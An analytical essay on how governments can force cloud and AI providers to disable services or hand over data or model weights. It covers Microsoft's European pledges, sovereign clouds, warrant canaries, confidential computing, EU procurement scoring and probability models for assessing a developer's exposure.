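In April 2025, when European customers were nervous about the Trump administration, Microsoft promised to contest any order to stop its cloud operations in Europe. According to text reposted from Microsoft, the company would act "promptly and vigorously" and use every available legal avenue, including litigation. A board made up only of European nationals would oversee its European data centres. Forrester's *Microsoft Races To Reassure Anxious Tech Execs In Europe* adds that Microsoft would write the promise into contracts with European governments and the European Commission. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said at the Atlantic Council that such an order was "exceedingly unlikely".

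Smith also planned for defeat in court. If Microsoft were losing, it would put continuity arrangements in place, including letting European partners run the services from backup copies of its code in Switzerland, according to *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders* (Chan, 2025). This is the more valuable part of the promise because it could still help after a judge had ruled against the company, though its value depends on whether the partners have practised running the services.

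The promise concerned orders to stop a service, and Microsoft has offered less assurance about orders to hand over data. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French public-sector data would never go to the American authorities, as heise online's *Not sovereign* reports. According to ActuIA, a French publication on AI, Microsoft would resist requests it considered unfounded but would supply the data if the law compelled it.

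The inquiry at the Assemblée nationale returned to the question in May 2026, when its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked Microsoft, Google and AWS whether they would have to hand over French data after losing every appeal. Google's representative said that the company obeyed judges in every country where it operated. Microsoft's representative said that it had never given a European public body's data to American authorities, and that there had been one case involving a private company in three years. The AWS representative said that the situation had never arisen. Chatelain took the lack of a plain no as a yes, and the CLOUD Act supports her interpretation. Still, Microsoft's one case in three years suggests that such handovers are rare, at least among the requests its French managers know about.

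Two events in 2025 tested how Microsoft behaves when a government targets one customer. In February, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May, two weeks after Microsoft made its European promises, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

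Both statements can be true if Khan lost his account and the court kept its service. It is unclear who made the decision and whether Microsoft told the court it had a choice. Microsoft also said it did not cut off four of the court's judges when the United States sanctioned them that June, so sanctions don't seem to lead automatically to disconnection. The court has nevertheless adopted openDesk, an open-source office suite from Germany. Microsoft's promise to contest an order to "suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe" might not cover an order to cut off one person, so customers most at risk of a targeted order have reason to read the wording closely.

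The other case involved Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in Gujarat, India, and is 49 per cent owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and within days Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services. According to Nayara, neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services around 30 July, before the court had ruled.

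Nobody outside Microsoft knows how much the lawsuit contributed, since the company was also discussing the matter with the EU and had a large Indian business to protect. Still, EU sanctions affected an Indian refinery through its American supplier, which operates in Europe, so an assessment for a customer like Nayara needs to include the EU.

A promise to sue protects a customer much less when an order takes effect immediately. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports Anthropic's claim that it received a 90-minute ultimatum in June. No contract could have secured a court ruling in that time. A better clause would commit the developer to something it controls, such as installing a working copy on the customer's machines before any dispute.

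### Sovereign clouds

AWS, Microsoft and Google have about 70 per cent of the European cloud market. All three now offer or supply what the industry calls sovereign clouds, which are meant to keep foreign governments out by separating the service from the parent company. These services differ a good deal in who owns them.

| Service | Who owns and runs it | What American law could still reach |
|---|---|---|
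| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, through European companies with European staff | Amazon itself, and perhaps customers' data through it |
| S3NS | The French defence company Thales; Google has an observer without a vote or veto | Google's software updates and American chips |
| Bleu | The French companies Orange and Capgemini | Microsoft's software updates and American chips |

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. It says that nobody outside Europe has operational control and that the service could continue if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. If so, the design should help considerably against an order to disable the service. It should help less against an order for data, because the CLOUD Act covers data that a provider controls, and an American judge might decide that Amazon controls its own subsidiaries. AWS's best defense against such an order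 is that its hardware prevents its operators from reading customers' data, so it has no means of obtaining the data to disclose.

S3NS is further from American reach because Google can't direct it. In December 2025, S3NS obtained SecNumCloud, a demanding French security certification that limits foreign ownership. Google's representative told the inquiry that Google itself could never qualify because it is American "by nationality and capital". The project took five years. The certification covers computing infrastructure and development platforms, but not ready-made office software. S3NS's customers are more exposed to France because the French state is Thales's largest shareholder. That won't concern a French ministry, but it might concern a foreign newspaper with a source in the French government.

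S3NS still runs on Google's technology and benefits from research Google funds. If the United States banned exports of updates, Thales could keep the existing system running for a while, but security flaws would accumulate. With AI, the loss would come sooner, because a customer could get the latest closed American model only if an American developer were willing and legally free to deliver it. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar distinction for whole countries, between running models and training them.

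### Warrant canaries, reports and lawsuits

Other safeguards are meant to reveal demands to the public. A warrant canary is a statement a company regularly publishes saying that it has not received a certain kind of secret order. If an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer why.

Riseup, a small American collective that provides email to activists, failed to renew its canary in late 2016, and users suspected a secret order. In February 2017 Riseup confirmed that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants, both about accounts involved in extortion. The lapsed canary warned users months before Riseup could speak, but they couldn't learn from it whose accounts were affected, and many feared a far broader demand. The canary also didn't prevent Riseup from handing over the data. American courts have not decided whether a government can make a company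 keep publishing a canary that has become false.

A developer could publish a canary with each new model, stating that no government had required changes to the model. This would address a risk that ordinary transparency reports miss, because they mostly count requests for data. But a developer under a secrecy order might have to keep publishing the statement, and one that removed it for an innocent reason would cause needless alarm.

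Transparency reports are more detailed but slower, and American law limits what they can reveal about national security demands. Google's French representative told the inquiry that the company could give only rough ranges for foreign intelligence orders, such as 0 to 500. A range that starts at zero doesn't show whether Google received any. AWS said that it had never given the American government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States, even in response to secret demands. Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chairman, doubted that a company could report such exact numbers about secret orders. Nobody outside the company and the government can check AWS's claim.

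The reports show that, contrary to a common impression, the French government is the one most likely to ask for a French user's data. Google receives almost 15,000 requests a year in France and answers about 80 per cent of them. No European sovereign cloud is meant to prevent these requests.

Lawsuits have been most effective at loosening secrecy. The ACLU got the government to lift the gag on Signal's 2016 subpoena by formally objecting, and in late 2025 it persuaded a court to relax a one-year gag on the demand about 37 numbers. Companies have had less success winning a general right to speak about the demands they receive. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could stop Twitter from publishing the exact number of national security demands it had received.

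Litigation has mostly delayed the demands themselves. Microsoft held off a demand for emails stored in Ireland for four years, and Apple's 2016 court fight spared it from writing new software for the FBI. Apple's British case is still undecided. Both companies could keep selling their main products during the litigation, unlike a developer whose best model is offline.

### What carries over to AI

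Signal can deliver a message without decrypting it, but a computer running an ordinary hosted model must hold the request in usable form, together with the weights, to answer it. Customers can protect files in a cloud company's storage by keeping their own encryption keys, as Microsoft's representative pointed out to the French inquiry. Those keys don't protect text while the model is processing it. Cryptographers can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but their methods are still far too slow for the largest models.

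A developer can instead delete conversations quickly, but a court can override that policy. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The obligation lasted until late September. It didn't affect business customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI never stored their conversations. Although this order came from a private lawsuit, a prosecutor could benefit from the same kind of order. The episode is good evidence that a promise to delete conversations is a weaker safeguard than never storing them.

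Keeping no records reduces safety because it makes it harder for a developer to notice, for example, someone spending three weeks planning an attack. Anthropic adopted its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 for this reason. The choice depends partly on whether the customer fears misuse by other customers or a government with a warrant more.

Confidential computing can reduce this conflict. A chip encrypts a sealed area of memory so that even the people who run the machine can't read it. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint is on a public list, the customer's device encrypts the request so that only the sealed area can read it. The model answers inside that area, and the system encrypts the reply, then erases both the request and the reply. Filters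 can also run there, blocking dangerous requests without showing them to the developer's staff.

Apple launched a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 and publishes the software so researchers can inspect it. Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Signal, has built a chatbot called Confer that runs open-weight models in sealed hardware. The approach is therefore practical, at least for some models.

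If a government demanded old conversations from such a service, the developer would have none to give. To collect new ones, the government would have to order the developer to run different software, which would have a different fingerprint. Customers' devices would reject that software unless the developer added it to the public list, where outsiders could notice it. The same check would make it harder to serve one customer a secretly altered model, provided the fingerprint covered the weights and standing instructions as well as the software. Sealed hardware therefore offers some protection against a demand to alter the service, which Signal's approach does not.

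TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from sealed areas on Intel and AMD processors, and also undermined the checks on Nvidia's AI chips. The attacker needs physical access to the machine. Chip companies generally don't try to defend against attackers with that access, but a government with a warrant for a data centre could easily get it. A government might also demand that the chip manufacturer sign a false fingerprint. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so this risk is greater for a customer worried about the US government than for one worried about the French government. No government is publicly known to have tried either method against an AI service.

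Confidential computing can make a model easier for a government to disable. A developer can install a closed model in a customer's data centre and stop the customer from copying it by encrypting the weights so that they can be decrypted only inside sealed hardware. If the hardware needs a new key from the developer every month, a government can stop the model by making the developer withhold the key. The assessor should ask whether the installation would keep working for a year without contact from the developer's headquarters.

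A copy without such a lock, whether on an isolated network or downloaded as published weights, is the strongest protection against a shutdown. The customer also holds the conversations, so a government that wants them has to approach the customer. This suits a foreign ministry better than a small company, which may find it harder than Microsoft would to resist the police in its own country. The customer also needs its own filters and staff.

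None of these methods protects the weights from a government that can compel the developer, even those that best protect a customer's conversations and access. Signal can refuse a demand for messages because it has no use for them, but a developer needs its weights to run its service. The developer could divide them among data centres in several countries so that no single government could seize them all. But then each of those governments could stop the model by closing one site, and the developer would still need a way to assemble the weights for further training.

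| Safeguard | Demand | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping almost no data | Hand over data | Signal, 2016 to 2026 | Worked; at most two dates per account in the subpoena replies described above |
| Refusing to surrender a shared key | Hand over data | Lavabit, 2013 | Failed after six weeks; company closed |
| Storing data abroad, under an American company | Hand over data | Microsoft Ireland, 2013 to 2018 | Worked until Congress changed the law |
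| Storing data abroad, under a European company | Hand over data | Swift, from 2010 | Partly worked; access continued on negotiated terms |
| European headquarters and a law against complying | Disable a service | Swift and Iranian banks, 2018 | Failed under threat of US sanctions |
| Local trustee | Hand over data | Microsoft's German cloud | Untested; closed for commercial reasons |
| Promise to contest a shutdown | Disable a service | No known order to halt Microsoft's European cloud | Untested |
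| Customer sues the provider | Disable a service | Nayara Energy, 2025 | Service returned within days; cause uncertain |
| Sovereign cloud | Hand over data or disable a service | No public case | Untested |
| Warrant canary | Secret handover | Riseup, 2016 to 2017 | Warned users; did not stop the handover |
| Never storing AI conversations | Hand over data | OpenAI's preservation order, 2025 | Worked for customers with that arrangement |
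| Confidential computing for AI | Hand over conversations or secretly alter a model | No public case | Untested against a government; researchers have broken it with physical access |
| Copy run by the customer | Disable a model | No public order aimed at a foreign customer's copy | Untested; installed version should keep running |
| Dividing weights among countries | Hand over weights | No public case | Untested; would make a shutdown easier |

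## Scoring a developer, with a worked example

Once an assessor has filled in the table of governments and demands, customers will want a single number to compare developers, and procurement offices will want one to rank bids. The European Commission faced this problem with cloud companies, and parts of its solution are worth copying.

### How the European Commission scores cloud services

In October 2025 the European Commission invited cloud companies to bid to serve the EU's institutions, and it wanted to know how much control foreigners had over each service. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) sets out eight objectives and gives each a weight.

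| Objective | Weight | Example of what evaluators consider |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Whether the service could survive a request to stop it |
| Legal | 10% | Exposure to foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act |
| Data and AI | 10% | Whether only the customer controls the encryption keys |
| Operational | 15% | Whether Europeans could run the service alone |
| Supply chain | 20% | Where the hardware and software come from |
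| Technology | 15% | Open standards and open-source licences |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Whether Europeans can patch the software without foreign suppliers |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | Energy efficiency and reuse of equipment |

Evaluators give the service an assurance level from 0 to 4 on each objective. At level 0, foreigners have exclusive control. At level 2, European law applies and is enforceable, but the service still depends on foreigners in important ways. At level 4, Europeans control everything and the service has no critical foreign dependencies. The Commission rejects any bid that falls below the minimum level on any objective.

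Evaluators rank the remaining bids by percentage score. For each of the eight objectives, they divide the bidder's points by the maximum and multiply the result by the objective's weight. They then add up the eight weighted scores.

A percentage like this can hide a fatal weakness. Suppose a bidder gets full marks on everything except the legal objective, where it gets none because a foreign court could make it hand over every file. It would score 90 per cent and beat a rival that earned 85 per cent on every objective. A bidder's ability to keep the service running despite a request to stop it carries even less weight, because it is one of six factors in the strategic objective. If the six counted equally, it would contribute 2.5 per cent of the total, half as much as environmental sustainability.

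The minimum levels are meant to catch such cases. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* explains that a service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective, and that this level takes precedence over the percentage. The Commission also gave the legal objective a low weight because other parts of the tender already covered legal risks. An assessor who uses the percentages without the minimum levels would lose the protection they provide.

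CISPE's *No Such Thing as "75% Sovereign"* (2025), a statement by a European cloud trade association, argues that a service can't be partly sovereign, just as food can't be 75 per cent organic. The tender gives little support to CISPE's prediction that most European providers would score lower than the big foreign ones. According to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), all four winning bids came from European companies or partnerships. Three reached level 3, and a partnership using S3NS's Google-based service reached level 2. But CISPE's complaint about averages still applies to bids that meet the minimum. PPC Land's *EU's cloud sovereignty plan gives more points to efficiency than independence* points out that a service at level 2 throughout could outscore one at level 4.

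A yes-or-no label is a poor fit for an AI developer, because a lab can be hard to shut down but easy to force into handing over data. *Assessing Cloud Sovereignty* (2026), a paper from the German industry association Bitkom, recommends judging each use separately. Bitkom has the better argument on this point, though its members include most of the big global technology companies, which would benefit from a flexible test. CISPE's European members would likewise benefit from a strict one.

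Using the lowest level as the overall result could also put almost every leading AI lab in the same category, because they depend on TSMC. The Commission's guidance concedes that level 4 isn't realistic today because Europe similarly depends on foreign chips.

### A simple model of compulsion

An assessor can instead estimate the expected loss from one government making one demand over a chosen period:

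**Expected loss = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds**

These three terms correspond roughly to CFIUS's threat, vulnerability and consequence. The middle one takes the most work, because a government usually has several routes to what it wants and needs only one of them to succeed. If the routes are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failing. For three routes with chances of success p₁, p₂ and p₃:

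**Chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)**

Suppose a foreign company owns an American lab, and the owner's government wants the lab's weights. The figures here and in the later examples are invented.

| Route | Without a proxy board | With a proxy board |
|---|---|---|
| Seize a server in the owner's country that holds a full copy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pressure an engineer who lives there and has access to the weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
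| Make the owner instruct the lab | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| At least one route succeeds | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Without a proxy board, the chance that all three routes fail is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.03. The proxy board nearly closes the route through the owner but raises that chance only to 0.0475, so the government still has about a 95 per cent chance of getting the weights.

Now suppose the lab removes its copy from the owner's country, which reduces the chance of success through the server from 0.9 to 0.1. The overall chance falls to 0.73 without a proxy board and 0.57 with one. The proxy board now reduces the overall chance by 16 percentage points, up from two, because closing a route makes a difference only when all the other routes would have failed. A lab should usually start with the route most likely to succeed, but it shouldn't dismiss a safeguard just because it achieves little by itself.

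The difference is also large in dollar terms. If there is a 20 per cent chance of an attempt over five years, and losing the weights would cost the lab $10 billion, its expected loss is $1.94 billion before it makes any changes. A proxy board alone reduces that by $35 million, which might not cover the cost of running the board. Removing the server copy alone reduces it by $480 million, and doing both reduces it by $795 million.

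The basic formula treats a failed attempt as harmless, although Anthropic lost business in February by refusing. An assessor can correct this by adding the product of the chance of an attempt, the chance that it fails, and the harm from refusing. If refusing would cost this lab $2 billion, the combined saving falls from $795 million to about $636 million, because a lab that is better able to resist will incur that loss more often.

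### False precision, missing routes and shared failures

Nobody can know whether a route's chance of success is 0.9 or 0.8. If the plausible ranges for the three routes are 0.7 to 0.95, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.6, the overall chance is between 83 and 99 per cent. Publishing "97 per cent" would be falsely precise, and "very likely" with the range would be more honest. Nor could an assessor say with any confidence that a lab at 97 per cent is more exposed than another at 95. Comparing the same lab with and without a safeguard is more reliable, because most of the uncertain figures are the same in both calculations.

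Overlooking a route can cause a larger error, because it has the same effect as giving that route no chance of success. If the assessor hadn't known about the server abroad, the original estimate would have been 70 per cent instead of 97.

Official schemes can miss routes too. heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports CISPE's complaint that C3A, cloud criteria from the German information security agency (BSI), allows American cloud giants to work as subcontractors. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would assess software but not hardware. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, object that software and hardware dependence are closely connected. The Commission was more thorough in its own tender. It asked 19 of its 43 questions separately for each technical layer, such as storage and networks, and examined suppliers as well as subcontractors.

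The formula also assumes that the routes are independent, which they often aren't. This matters little in the example: even if the routes overlapped as much as possible, so that the weaker ones worked only when the server route did, the overall chance would fall only from 97 to 90 per cent.

Dependence matters much more when a government has to overcome several barriers in a row. Suppose it needs to get past a court, a board and a rule that staff in two countries must approve any copying. Each barrier has a 10 per cent chance of giving way in normal times and a 90 per cent chance in a crisis, and there is a one in five chance that the demand comes during a crisis. On average, each barrier gives way 26 per cent of the time. Cubing 0.26 suggests the government has less than a 2 per cent chance of overcoming all three.

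The correct figure is almost 15 per cent, because the barriers tend to fail together. In a crisis the government has a 73 per cent chance of overcoming all three, and crises account for nearly all of the risk. An assessor can avoid this mistake by assessing peacetime and crisis separately and combining the results only at the end.

### Two imaginary labs

Suppose a health service in an allied country is choosing between two American labs with equally good models. Hearth runs its model only in American data centres. Outpost also installs complete copies of its model on customers' machines in ten allied countries, including this one. Assume that, over five years, the US government has a 20 per cent chance of trying to cut off the health service, and each of the ten host governments has a 20 per cent chance of trying to get the weights.

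An American order to Hearth would have a 95 per cent chance of cutting off the health service, and pressure on Hearth's cloud company would have a 60 per cent chance. The chance that at least one would succeed is 98 per cent. Outpost can't reach its installed copies, so Washington would have to persuade the local contractor that maintains the machines (a 15 per cent chance of success) or the health service itself (5 per cent). The chance that at least one of these attempts would succeed is 19 per cent.

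Hearth has no copy of its weights abroad, so a host government that tries to get them has only a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, perhaps by pressuring a visiting engineer. For Outpost the chance is 50 per cent, because officials can enter the building where the copy is. The chance that a particular host government both tries to get Outpost's weights and succeeds is therefore 10 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent.

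Outpost could use sealed hardware that needs a new key from headquarters every month. Suppose this reduces a host government's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1. But if an American order to withhold the key had a 0.95 chance of working, Outpost's customers would be almost as exposed to a shutdown as Hearth's.

| Risk over five years | Hearth | Outpost | Outpost with monthly keys |
|---|---|---|---|
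| US government cuts off the health service | 20% | 4% | 19% |
| At least one host government gets the weights | 4% | 65% | 18% |

The health service should probably choose Outpost, because a shutdown could close its clinics, whereas a leak of the weights would mostly hurt other people. Averaging the two risks would make Hearth look much safer, with about 12 per cent compared with about 35 per cent for the ordinary version of Outpost. Outpost's investors, or an official worried about terrorists getting the model, might reasonably prefer Hearth.

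The table leaves out the US government's chance of getting the weights, which is about the same for both labs because both keep a copy in the US. It also leaves out the harm if the government blocked new versions and a lab's existing copy became outdated. The assessor should include this in the estimate of harm.

### Rehearsing a Friday-evening order

The best way to check many of these estimates is to stage an order and see what happens. The order of 12 June is a good template because it came at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, explained little and took effect at once. The assessor sends the developer a mock letter that bars foreign nationals, including employees, from using its best model. Only a few executives know about it beforehand. Staff carry out the order on a test copy of the service so that no customer loses access, and an observer records:

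- when someone with authority to act read the letter
- how long it took to stop the model on the developer's own service and at each cloud company
- whether approved domestic customers could have stayed connected, and whether enough domestic staff were available to serve them
- when the lawyers had a request ready for a judge
- when customers would have received a notice, and whether it was accurate.

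The assessor can make the exercise harder an hour later by sending a second letter that forbids staff from discussing the first, or a message from a foreign government that prohibits the shutdown.

To rehearse a handover of the weights, staff copy a harmless file of the same size while the observer records who approves the copy and whether the security team notices. To rehearse an alteration, an engineer makes a small change to the test service's standing instructions, and a separate team of testers tries to find it.

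Customers with their own copy should rehearse too. According to heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*, C3A requires a documented procedure for disconnecting a cloud service from its non-European operator. The provider must test it at least once a year and record the results. arc42's *C3A* adds that customers' own connections stay up during the disconnection, so the test shows whether they can still use the service. But Caspers, an official at the BSI, the German agency, told heise that services such as Amazon's European cloud won't be able to run completely decoupled for years.

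The length of the test therefore matters. A model that runs offline for a weekend may still stop after 90 days, when its licence expires. The customer can check for this by setting the clock forward on a test machine.

Passing a single rehearsal is weak statistical evidence. Even after ten passes, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26 per cent, since a system that fails that often still has a 5 per cent chance of passing all ten. Rehearsals are more useful for finding particular faults, such as the only working password being held by an engineer who is on a plane and can't be reached.

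A rehearsal also can't show whether the developer would resist a real order. I would still run one, even though the practice may help a government by making staff faster at carrying out a shutdown.

The practice is worth that burden on customers, because a developer that has never tried to comply narrowly will probably have to switch everything off, as Anthropic did.

### What the developer should prove

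The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), part of a proposed EU law, describe four assurance levels and contain a useful list of evidence to ask for. A cloud service must meet every criterion for a level, so strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. If a foreign government or company controls the provider, auditors should ask for evidence that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with foreign requests to access data, or to disrupt or degrade the service.

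That wording sets a much higher standard than a promise to refuse. An assessor should test each kind of inability separately, because one can disappear while the others remain. Microsoft's legal protection in the Irish email case ended when Congress changed the law. The next software update can remove a technical barrier, and hiring someone with the missing skill can remove an operational one.

For an AI developer, the evidence might include network diagrams, a list of everyone who can log in to the machines that hold the weights, and the results of a disconnection test. The annexes also call for a tested plan for switching to other software. A customer could similarly practise moving its work to a different model.

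Some of the proposed evidence is weaker. Auditors should ask for a record of all foreign requests and the provider's responses, and for proof that the provider will tell the customer about any such request and confirm that it refused. An American secrecy order could forbid the provider from disclosing any of this, so an empty record doesn't prove that no request arrived. Auditors may accept a declaration from the provider's management about less obvious sources of foreign control. The Commission's guidance reports that checking bidders' declarations took considerable effort in the 2025 tender.

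William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* explains that, under the proposal, an American-controlled company would normally fail level 3 however well it designed its systems. The rule is sensible for a government's most sensitive work but too blunt for comparing American labs with one another. The law firm doesn't expect the EU to adopt the proposal before 2027, but customers can put similar requirements in their contracts now.

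Promises shouldn't count as barriers in the calculation. A promise to sue can at best shorten an immediate shutdown, so it belongs in the estimate of harm. Calculating the risk twice, once with only the safeguards that the developer has demonstrated and once with its promises included, can show how much depends on trust. If the results are 90 and 30 per cent, most of the customer's apparent safety depends on the developer's promises.

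### When to reassess

A yearly review can coincide with the disconnection test, but some events shouldn't wait for it. A new way of delivering the model can immediately add a route, as Outpost's monthly keys did. A failed rehearsal should change the score the same week. Some dates are known in advance. The Defense Production Act's compulsion powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them, and SpaceXAI can first give Anthropic notice in early 2027.

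A government's first attempt should also raise the estimate of how likely it is to try again. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that relations between a lab and a government are calm and a 10 per cent chance that they are hostile. If the chance of an attempt each year is 4 per cent when relations are calm and 50 per cent when they are hostile, the overall chance in the coming year is 8.6 per cent. If an attempt then occurs, the probability that relations are hostile rises from 10 to 58 per cent, and the chance of another attempt in the following year rises to about 31 per cent. An assessor who kept using 8.6 per cent because the dispute had been settled would understate the risk by more than two-thirds.
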